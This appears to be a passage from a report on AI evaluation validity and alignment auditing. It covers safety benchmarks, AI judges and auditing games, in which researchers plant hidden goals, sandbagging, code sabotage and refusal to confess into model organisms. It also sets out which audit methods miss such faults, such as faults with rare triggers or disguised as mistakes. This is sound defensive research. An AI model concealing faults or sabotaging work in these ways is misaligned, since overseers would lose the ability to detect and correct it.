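*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the last two with mathematics benchmarks such as MATH and FrontierMath. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, which treats each score as a hidden ability multiplied by a constant, plus an error specific to that test. But if the same scores correlate just as strongly with reading tests, the hidden ability may be general competence rather than mathematical reasoning.

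External validity asks whether the result holds with real patients, who write vaguely, leave things out and ask follow-up questions.

Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. If developers compete to lower the count of harmful replies, they may train their models to refuse, and people who need advice won't get it. Some theorists, including Borsboom and colleagues, don't think this belongs under validity. They consider a test valid if differences in the property cause differences in the score, however people use the result. Salaudeen and colleagues reject this definition because it leaves out how people use scores to make decisions. It seems sensible to check a test's accuracy and its consequences separately, since an accurate test can still have bad effects.

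The developer needs all five to claim that the model is safe enough to advise patients, but mainly needs good coverage and accurate counting to claim that roughly 5% of the model's replies to questions like these are harmful. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lacks some of the evidence needed to support a claim about general reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the GPQA paper doesn't correlate the scores with other tests of reasoning, and that it remains unclear how much of a score reflects memorised facts.

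If a score reliably predicts an outcome, people can use it to predict that outcome without agreeing on which ability it measures. A "deception" test that predicted serious incidents would be valuable even if nobody could define deception. But serious incidents are rare, so it would take a long time to show that the test predicts them.

Without such predictions, evaluators have to argue from theory. Psychologists use a nomological network, a map of how abstract properties relate to each other and to things people can observe. AI has no such map, which Salaudeen and colleagues regard as a gap. This is a bigger problem for propensity evaluations than for most capability evaluations, because what counts as scheming is much less clear than what counts as breaking into a server.

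### What benchmark authors check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how developers of language-model benchmarks deal with these questions. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then checked those 522 by hand and coded 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

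Most of the papers (78%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what was intended, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

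The reviewers also explain how reusing questions can make a test misleading. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore won't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Evaluators who build a biosecurity test from old student exams should expect similar problems, because the examiners chose those questions to test students, without considering which steps of making a weapon are hard.

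Bean and colleagues had two people code a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, but the 16% for statistical testing would still be low after allowing for moderate coding error. A more serious limitation is that the review covers conference papers on all kinds of ability, and only 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment. It also leaves out tests that developers built and released without peer review.

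In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 (81%) cover only risks and triggers that their developers chose in advance, using, for example, a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of risk. Five test for problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as models doing worse on unfamiliar data, and only two could reveal a risk that nobody had foreseen.

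A fixed list is useful because it lets evaluators compare models on the same questions. But describing the result as "safety" overstates it, because the test measures only resistance to these 400 prompts.

The second main finding is that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring, so an insulting joke and a usable recipe for nerve gas can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as an industry standard. The review also found that 143 benchmarks consist of single exchanges, although much of the harm people worry about develops over a long conversation or task. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends, which is fair for this kind of manual coding.

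They also object to calling the share of failed prompts a probability of harm, because the frequency of harm in use also depends on how often people make that type of request. They suggest multiplying the failure rate by the request's share of real traffic. If a model fails on 5% of prompts in each of two categories, but users make requests in one category a hundred times as often, that category leads to a hundred times as many harmful replies.

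This correction can create its own construct problem. In a trial benchmark on American teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%, in scenarios about suicide attempts. Their estimate of the potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they assumed it had 59% of the users and Claude had 3%. That estimate is useful for deciding which product to fix first, but not for comparing how safely the two models behave.

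### When a safety score follows general ability

The best-known evidence of poor discriminant validity in safety tests comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability. The term "safetywashing" means presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a capability score. They took each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The capability score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of these results that varies most across the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then rescored the safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer, ranked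 the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation).

| Benchmark | What researchers use it to test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Ways of supervising models on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
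| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that is useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%, and the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. So TruthfulQA correlated with general capability about as strongly as the two mathematics sections do with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability or the computing power used in training.

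A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is invalid. More capable models may actually be less prone to repeating myths, in which case a higher TruthfulQA score reflects a real improvement. But the developer can't present that score as the result of special safety work, or as a sign that the model is safer in other respects. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

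The individual figures are imprecise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 33% across 26 models is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so they provide less independent information than 26 unrelated models would.

BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves. In one, the question doesn't contain enough information to answer, and a biased model fills the gap with a stereotype. In the other, the text supplies the answer, so the model mostly needs to read carefully. Scores on the first half correlated with capability at −37%, and scores on the second at 77%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second half as a safety metric when it was meant as a control.

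The other case is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A popular measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. When *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is how often the model is right at that confidence, the score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error. The second gets smaller as the model becomes more accurate, whatever its calibration. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time but always reports 80% confidence. It scores 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07. Another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, which is perfect calibration, and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The badly calibrated model gets a much better (lower) score. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy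 and the Brier score, but only 20.1% when they used the square root of the first term alone. The Brier score is fine for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but misleading for comparing different models.

These correlations describe models from 2024 and can change with each generation. ANLI, a reading test designed to trick the models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. The later reviews found related weaknesses. Bean and colleagues found that only 35% of papers compared their benchmark with others for similar properties, which is a first step towards checking convergent validity. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks took their definitions or measures from an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Neither review recalculated the correlations,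 so they can't show whether the figure is still around half. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and this seems easy enough to repeat for each new generation of models.

### Scoring benchmarks by how they can fail

A decision-maker who can't investigate every benchmark might want a rating. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer one called BenchRisk in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They studied 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 measures that would reduce that risk.

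Each failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and the risk is the product of the two. A benchmark gets points for the risk that its authors remove. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can keep adjusting their model until it passes. McGregor and colleagues gave this a severity of 0.8. The organisation behind AILuminate, a commercial safety benchmark, restricts testing on demand, and McGregor and colleagues estimated that this cuts the likelihood by 0.7. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and gets no points for this failure mode.

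The points add up to scores from 0 to 100 in five areas: correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency, intelligibility (whether users understand the result) and longevity (whether the test stays informative). AILuminate had the highest average, 74. TruthfulQA averaged 38, and MACHIAVELLI, which tests for harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games, averaged 31, although McGregor and colleagues consider some of its particular failure modes out of scope. TruthfulQA and MACHIAVELLI both scored 0 for longevity. Most benchmarks did badly on longevity, mainly because academics publish their questions so that others can replicate the work.

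McGregor and colleagues report both the average and the lowest of the five scores. The lowest is probably more useful, as with readiness levels.

BenchRisk itself needs validation. Its severities and likelihoods are expert estimates. When five BenchRisk authors separately assessed BBQ, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures, which is moderate agreement (0.53 on a scale like the one above). One BenchRisk author also helped write AILuminate, the top-scoring benchmark. The maintainers plan to accept benchmark authors' statements about their own precautions without requiring evidence. They also tried to check whether benchmarks with high longevity scores take longer to reach their ceiling, but drew no conclusion because the seven they could compare were too few. For now, BenchRisk is a good list of questions to ask before relying on a benchmark. Its scores describe known precautions, so a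 74 is not a measured chance that the benchmark gives the right answer.

### Why the same model gets different scores

Even a test that measures the right property gives unstable scores if incidental details affect the results. Bean and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in a question's wording. They recommend including several versions of each question, which human exams rarely do because people recognize more easily than models that two phrasings mean the same thing.

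The required answer format can also affect the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which software can read easily. A model that gives the right answer but misplaces a bracket gets no credit. In a test for dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators can distinguish formatting errors from a lack of knowledge by testing the format on its own and allowing retries.

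Scores also vary with the tools and software around the model. The paper introducing GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave its model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't obscure the model's reasoning. Bean and colleagues would prefer to build such tools into the benchmark, because otherwise one team's model has a calculator and another's doesn't, and the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

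Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an ordinary user who stumbles on the prompt and tries it once has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, while a persistent attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts a reported attack success rate allows.

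Elicitation also includes repeated attempts. Bean and colleagues cite work by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from replies that the models were unlikely to produce. The models could do the tasks but usually didn't, which is a reason to count the best attempt in a capability evaluation. In a propensity evaluation, the usual behaviour also matters, and the best attempt would misrepresent it.

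Testing models with the same procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* says it isn't necessary either. If the claim is about maximum ability, two teams can use different prompts as long as each gets the best performance from its own model.

To make results repeatable, Yu and colleagues advise evaluators to record the date, the exact model version, the settings, the random seeds, the full system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the version of any AI judge, and the scoring rules. In their review, 94% of benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but fewer measure it by running the test several times or varying the prompts.

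A good study would change one thing at a time. The evaluators would run the identical test five times, then reword the prompts, then switch to another team's software, and report how far the score moved at each step. In a trial across several laboratories, like the OECD's, the institutes could first use a shared procedure and then their own. If their scores agree only when they use the shared procedure, the score depends heavily on choices that the procedure happens to fix.

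Small errors can also build up in an automated evaluation, where one program may write the scenarios, a second run them and a third grade the results. *Measurement Without Validity* models this as three layers whose failures compound. As a rough illustration, if each of three stages is correct in 90% of cases and their errors are independent, all three are correct in about 73% of cases.

### When an AI model does the marking

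Software can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters, but deciding whether a free-text reply is harmful requires reading it. Evaluators increasingly use another AI model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. The judge's mistakes become errors in the score. Yu and colleagues complain that the "truth" behind a safety score is often the output of an automated labeller that nobody has checked against real harm.

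Their own trial shows how this can happen. An AI judge marked the replies to teenagers in distress, and an expert also marked 30 of them. The two agreed on 77%. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 59% to 88%. The disagreements arose mainly where the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words, which is worrying because teenagers often hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. If the judge's errors are concentrated in the subtle cases, its average accuracy overstates its accuracy on the cases that matter most.

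A single agreement figure also doesn't show which way the judge errs. If 95% of replies are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with the experts 95% of the time but never catches a harmful reply. Evaluators should therefore report both the judge's detection rate (the share of harmful replies it catches) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags).

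McGregor and colleagues found that eight of the 26 benchmarks had no measures to address the risk of a poor marker. They also explain why AILuminate's judge is private. A developer with a copy could use it to check every reply and block those it would mark as unsafe. The model would then get a perfect score, including on the questions where the judge is wrong.

### A worked example: five harmful replies in 100

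In the medical test at the start of this section, the judge flagged five of the 100 replies. The obvious summary is that the model gives harmful replies 5% of the time.

Chance alone makes this rate uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works well when the count is small, gives a 95% range of about 2% to 11%. If a second model gets ten flags, twice as many, that is weak evidence that it is more dangerous, because two equally safe models would differ by five or more flags about 18% of the time. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their replies pair by pair can measure the difference more precisely.

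The interval also assumes 100 independent replies. If the evaluators asked 20 questions five times each, and the model always behaved the same way on a given question, they have one harmful result out of 20, and the interval is about 1% to 24%.

Next comes the judge. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If the true share of harmful replies is *h*, the share it flags will be

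0.90h + 0.03(1 − h)

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *h* gives the corrected rate:

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%

The 0.97 is the share of harmless replies that the judge labels harmless. The true rate is less than half the reported rate. Even a small false alarm rate matters because there are so many harmless replies. Out of 1,000 replies, about 23 would be harmful. The judge would catch 21 of them but would also flag 29 harmless replies, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

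Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because extra replies reduce random error but not the judge's bias. With 50 flags in 1,000 replies, the uncorrected interval narrows to about 3.8–6.5% and no longer contains the true rate of 2.3%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose the evaluators estimated the 3% false alarm rate from 100 replies that people had labeled harmless, three of which the judge flagged. The real rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 8%. At 1%, the corrected share of harmful replies is about 4.5%. At 5% or more, false alarms alone would explain all five flags, and the best estimate of that share is zero.

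The judge's error rates may also differ between models. A second model might also have a true rate of 2.3% but write long, cautious replies that mention many dangers, leading the judge to wrongly flag 8% of its harmless ones. The judge would then flag about ten in 100 of this model's replies, twice as many as for the first model, although the two are equally safe. Evaluators therefore need to check the judge on replies from each model they compare.

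With only 100 replies, people should read all of them. In a test with 10,000, they can read everything the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Reading the flagged replies works well. At the rates above, the judge would flag about 500, and the readers would find that roughly 207 of them are harmful. The random sample is much less informative, because the judge would miss only about 23 harmful replies among the other 9,500. A random 500 of those would include about one of the 23, and quite often none.

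## How much does a clean result tell us?

When an audit finds no serious fault in a model, either the model has none or the audit missed it. The more reliably the audit method detects faults that are present, the more strongly a clean result suggests that the model has none. A clean result can rule out a particular fault if the method always catches it, but carries no information if the method never finds anything. Real audits fall somewhere in between, and unless somebody has measured the method's detection rate, a clean result mainly shows that the auditors looked for faults.

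Researchers measure a detection rate with an auditing game, in which auditors search model organisms for planted faults without knowing what the faults are.

### The first blind games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train models like it, and then trained it not to reveal that goal. Four teams investigated the model. The three that found the goal could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and search its training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, much as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

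This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team went without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Three out of four is the share of teams that found one particular fault in one model, so it should not be read as a general detection rate of 75%. Even as an estimate of how often auditors would find that fault, it is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 95%.

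People can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, says it is also nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. The company therefore built AI agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents.

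Another of its agents started with a behaviour that the researchers had named, and had to build a test that could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs. Checking for a suspected fault therefore seems much easier than finding one that nobody has named, which is what an open-ended audit has to do.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game the UK AI Security Institute staged in late 2025 about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A red team of three or four people trained the models and chose the tests, aiming to defeat a blue team of the same size. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. To win outright, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. A referee also had to find its evidence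 for each accusation clear enough.

These rules penalise a team that suspects every model, which a game with a single guilty model can't do. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, meaning access only to a model's inputs and outputs, was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This isn't very surprising, since a wrong answer looks the same whether the model didn't know the right one or pretended not to. But it is a problem for screening tests, which are reassuring only if dangerous models don't fail on purpose.

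### What AuditBench measured

A handful of games can't show how detection varies between faults. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues addressed this with AuditBench, a set of 56 models covering 14 planted behaviours. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that demonstrate it, and in others with made-up documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a stronger method for some and a weaker one for others.

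The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It was told that each target had a planted behaviour, questioned the target until it had written a fixed amount of text, and then made ten guesses. If any of the ten matched the planted behaviour, the run counted as a success. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
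|---|---|
| Text completion (the target continues a piece of raw text), with a helper model writing the openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the target writes the user's next message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the auditor writes the start of the target's reply), with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, an open-source auditing agent | 30.9% |
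| Honesty steering (altering the target's internal states to push it towards honesty) | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the top three techniques made no difference. The helper wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and collected the replies, which the auditor rarely managed alone. The auditor never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal states, did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from planted documents and had weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same weaker training. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered the auditor's success rate by three to four percentage points.

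White-box tools did help with particular faults. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest group, an auditor that could only chat with the model found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal state into labelled features, the auditor found it in eight. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when using either of two black-box tools with helpers.

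Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the auditor, by checking whether their output pointed towards the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check failed to help the auditor, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the planted behaviour was faking solutions to competitive programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output format of such problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor asked generic coding questions and missed it.

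Someone who already knows the answer can easily see that a clue is relevant, but an auditor has to come up with the right hypothesis out of thousands. Tools can also mislead the auditor. For example, honesty steering often produced false confessions from models, and the auditor wasted time on them. So a developer who reports that a new tool "surfaces evidence" of hidden faults has not shown that an audit with the tool finds more of them.

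The 58.0% is an average over very different cases. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned from documents. The 58.0% average therefore implies a success rate of about 31% on models that had learned from demonstrations. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate more than about two percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

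A real audit's detection rate could be higher or lower than these figures. The agent had an advantage because it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses, but a stronger auditor with more time might do better. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false alarm rate.

### Anthropic's tests of its own audits

Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview reports four exercises in which the company tested parts of its auditing process on deliberately misaligned models. It says auditing caught the misaligned models in every exercise except the latest. The successes were not equally difficult, because among the models caught, researchers had extensively optimised only the one from Marks's game to make its fault hard to find.

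In another exercise, the automated audit that Anthropic also used on Mythos Preview examined ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, each instructed to behave oddly in some way, and found seven of the ten behaviours. The update counts this as a success. One of the three misses was passive sandbagging on research, which is easy to confuse with incompetence and which Anthropic says is relevant to the risks the update assesses. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* says the agents struggled with subtle behaviours and ones that are hard to bring out, such as hard-coding answers to programming tests. A commenter on Anthropic's original post asked why the audit seemed to fail more often on the more dangerous behaviours. Ten cases are too few to establish that pattern, but it is plausible, because a model that does its damage quietly is both more dangerous and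 harder to catch.

The April update says that no human took part in this exercise. But according to the original post, the agent gets its result by producing many suspicious-looking transcripts that a person must then review. So seven in ten is probably best understood as how often the evidence reaches a reviewer. How often the whole audit succeeds also depends on whether the reviewer notices that evidence.

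In an exercise from January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. They ran the company's automated audit on all five, and each audit produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

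The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports left out the evidence against the other two. Those two models' average scores didn't stand out either, because all five models misbehaved in erratic ways. Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the normal production model, which behaves much better.

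The result is good news about obvious sabotage, since guessing at random would identify all five models only 3% of the time. But five models are far too few to estimate the detection and false alarm rates precisely. Catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 44% to 100%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 66%. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say it would be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage always looked like an honest mistake, or one that behaved well whenever it recognised an audit.

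For the latest exercise, Anthropic trained a model to start inserting bugs and flaws into code once it had worked across several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic chose a behaviour that would be difficult to find, and the audit missed it, even though Anthropic hadn't trained the model to conceal it or avoid mentioning it.

Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its conclusions for several reasons. It had already said that its assessment may not detect behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the audit's scenarios and in trial use by staff. Nothing in its current internal use triggers this fault, so a real model that had it would do no harm until staff began working differently, for example with a new tool. Anthropic also found that its monitoring of models in use detects the harmful behaviour and its monitoring of training detects the data used to plant the fault.

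The first reason is fair, but it means that a clean audit is weak evidence against any fault with an unusual trigger. The second is weaker, because it only holds until habits change, and Anthropic itself calls the triggering conditions plausible in real use. The successful monitoring is the best reason, because it doesn't depend on the audit. But the check on training data works because somebody wrote data that teaches the fault. The same update lists kinds of misalignment that wouldn't be detectable in that data.

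The miss should make people less confident in the part of the case that rests on the audit. It doesn't refute the update's conclusion that the overall risk was very low, because that conclusion also rests on other safeguards. Anthropic has since raised that rating to "low" because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### The probability that a fault remains

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has a serious fault after a clean audit. It needs the probability before the audit (the prior, *p*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false alarm rate (*f*):

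p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that a model has the fault and the audit misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that a model doesn't have the fault and the audit passes it.

Suppose 5% of models like this one have a serious fault, and the audit raises a false alarm on 10% of the models without one. Both figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the fault and 950 don't. With a detection rate of 70%, the audit misses 15 of the 50 and passes 855 of the 950, so 15 of the 870 models with clean results, or 1.7%, have the fault. With AuditBench's detection rate of 35.5%, the audit misses about 32 of the 50, and 3.6% of the models with clean results have the fault.

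The first audit cuts the risk by about two-thirds, while the second cuts it by just over a quarter. The table shows the same calculation for other detection rates and for a prior of 20%.

| Detection rate | Risk left from a 5% prior | Risk left from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (average of all tools on AuditBench's hardest group) | 4.4% | 17.8% |
| 35.5% (AuditBench, ordinary chat) | 3.6% | 15.2% |
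| 58.0% (AuditBench, best tool) | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| 70% (Anthropic's ten planted behaviours) | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The prior matters more than most of the detection rates. If a developer has good independent reasons to think a fault is unlikely, a weak audit leaves the risk low, but mainly because it was low already. The developer should then present those reasons, rather than the clean audit, as the evidence. For someone who starts at 20%, even the 70% audit leaves nearly an 8% chance of a serious fault.

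As long as the false alarm rate is low, it hardly affects the meaning of a clean result. If it were zero, a clean result from the 70% audit would leave a 1.6% chance of a fault instead of 1.7%. At 50%, the chance would be 3.1%. The false alarm rate matters far more when the audit raises an alarm. At the original 10%, the audit would flag 35 faulty models and 95 sound ones, so an alarm would mean a 27% chance of a real fault, which is easily enough to justify reading the transcripts.

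The 70% is uncertain. Seven successes out of ten have a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 89%, so the risk left from a 5% prior could be anywhere from 3.4% down to 0.6%. This range also assumes that the ten behaviours are a random sample of the faults that might occur, which is not the case because researchers invented the behaviours.

A narrower range requires many more model organisms. To be 95% confident of a detection rate of at least 95%, a developer would have to catch 59 different planted faults without a miss. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 56 separate faults would.

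Repeating a weak audit helps less than it would if the misses were independent, because they tend to cluster. With independent misses, three clean results at 35.5% would bring the risk down from 5% to 1.9%, almost as low as a single audit at 70%. But across AuditBench, the auditor with ordinary chat identified the model that cares too much about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and the one that defers to users even when they are wrong in only 17, so repeating the audit mostly finds the first kind of fault again.

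Combining methods that miss different things works better than relying on one. Auditors with Petri's summaries did worse overall than those without them, but found the deferential model in 41 of 64 runs. A developer that runs both kinds of audit gets better coverage than either one's average success rate suggests.

### Faults that seldom show

Audits miss some faults because the model shows them only once in thousands of sessions. Suppose an audit has 2,300 sessions, roughly the size of Anthropic's automated audits, and the judge recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the model misbehaves in one session out of 1,000, the audit has a 90% chance of detecting the fault. At one in 10,000, the chance is 21%, and at one in 100,000 it is about 2%.

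If none of the 2,300 sessions shows the fault, auditors can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 0.13% of sessions like these. That limit is useful for an annoying habit, but not for an action that could do serious damage the first time, because a model that handles ten million sessions could still misbehave in about 13,000 of them. The calculation also treats the sessions as independent, but they aren't fully independent because the audit runs more than one session from each scenario.

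More sessions solve this problem only if some of them contain the trigger. The model with the external memory file misbehaved under conditions that the audit apparently never created, so more sessions of the same kind would have missed it too. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, where a model has bad aims in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, where something unusual brings them out. It considers its audits better evidence about coherent misalignment, because more of the test scenarios will reveal it, and relies more on trial use and monitoring for the context-dependent kind. This seems right, and a developer that reports a clean audit should say which kind it means.

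### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Everything so far depends on faults that researchers planted. Real audits are meant to find faults that arose naturally, and the main objection to auditing games is that the detection rate for those could be quite different.

Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that emerge by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that the kind of narrow training used to plant faults changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal states, whereas a fault that emerges by itself may be more spread out. Models that learned from documents about their own fault can also recite what they read. Treutlein and colleagues got incriminating statements out of their saboteurs by starting the models' replies for them, and warn that this might not work on a more realistic saboteur. They think the audit would probably have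 succeeded anyway, since it also found open sabotage by all three saboteurs.

Planted faults may also be harder to find than accidental ones. The models in AuditBench were trained not to confess, and the UK institute's red team was trying to avoid detection. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident has usually not been trained to hide it and may show it openly.

How researchers make a model organism can matter more than which fault they plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on medical models with planted biases, such as bias by race or gender. With black-box tools, the auditor succeeded more often on models that more readily described their bias (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). So a detection rate measured on such models may mainly show that the auditor can find faults that models readily describe.

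A model organism can also fail to show its fault clearly enough to be a fair test. Before using smaller versions of the AuditBench models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used preregistered criteria to check how clearly each one displayed its planted behaviour compared with the original model. They went ahead with seven. If a model barely has the fault, an auditor who finds nothing has hardly made a mistake, and counting that result as a miss makes the detection rate too low.

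Researchers usually answer this objection by building model organisms whose faults look natural. Anthropic trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, using realistic variants of its own training process. The automated audit rated each one less aligned than its ordinary counterpart. A brief manual review then found deception in all four that would have prompted a major investigation in a real product. These results are better evidence than those from the ten Sonnet 3.5 models, which were only following instructions to behave oddly.

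It only partly closes the gap. There were only four models, all from an older and much less capable generation than Mythos Preview. The review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four ordinary versions, as a side effect of how the researchers had trained them. Whether those count as four false alarms or four more faults depends on how serious a behaviour must be for the auditor to count it as a fault. Real audits have the same difficulty because auditors nearly always find something, so a "clean" result in practice means that nothing they found seemed serious enough.

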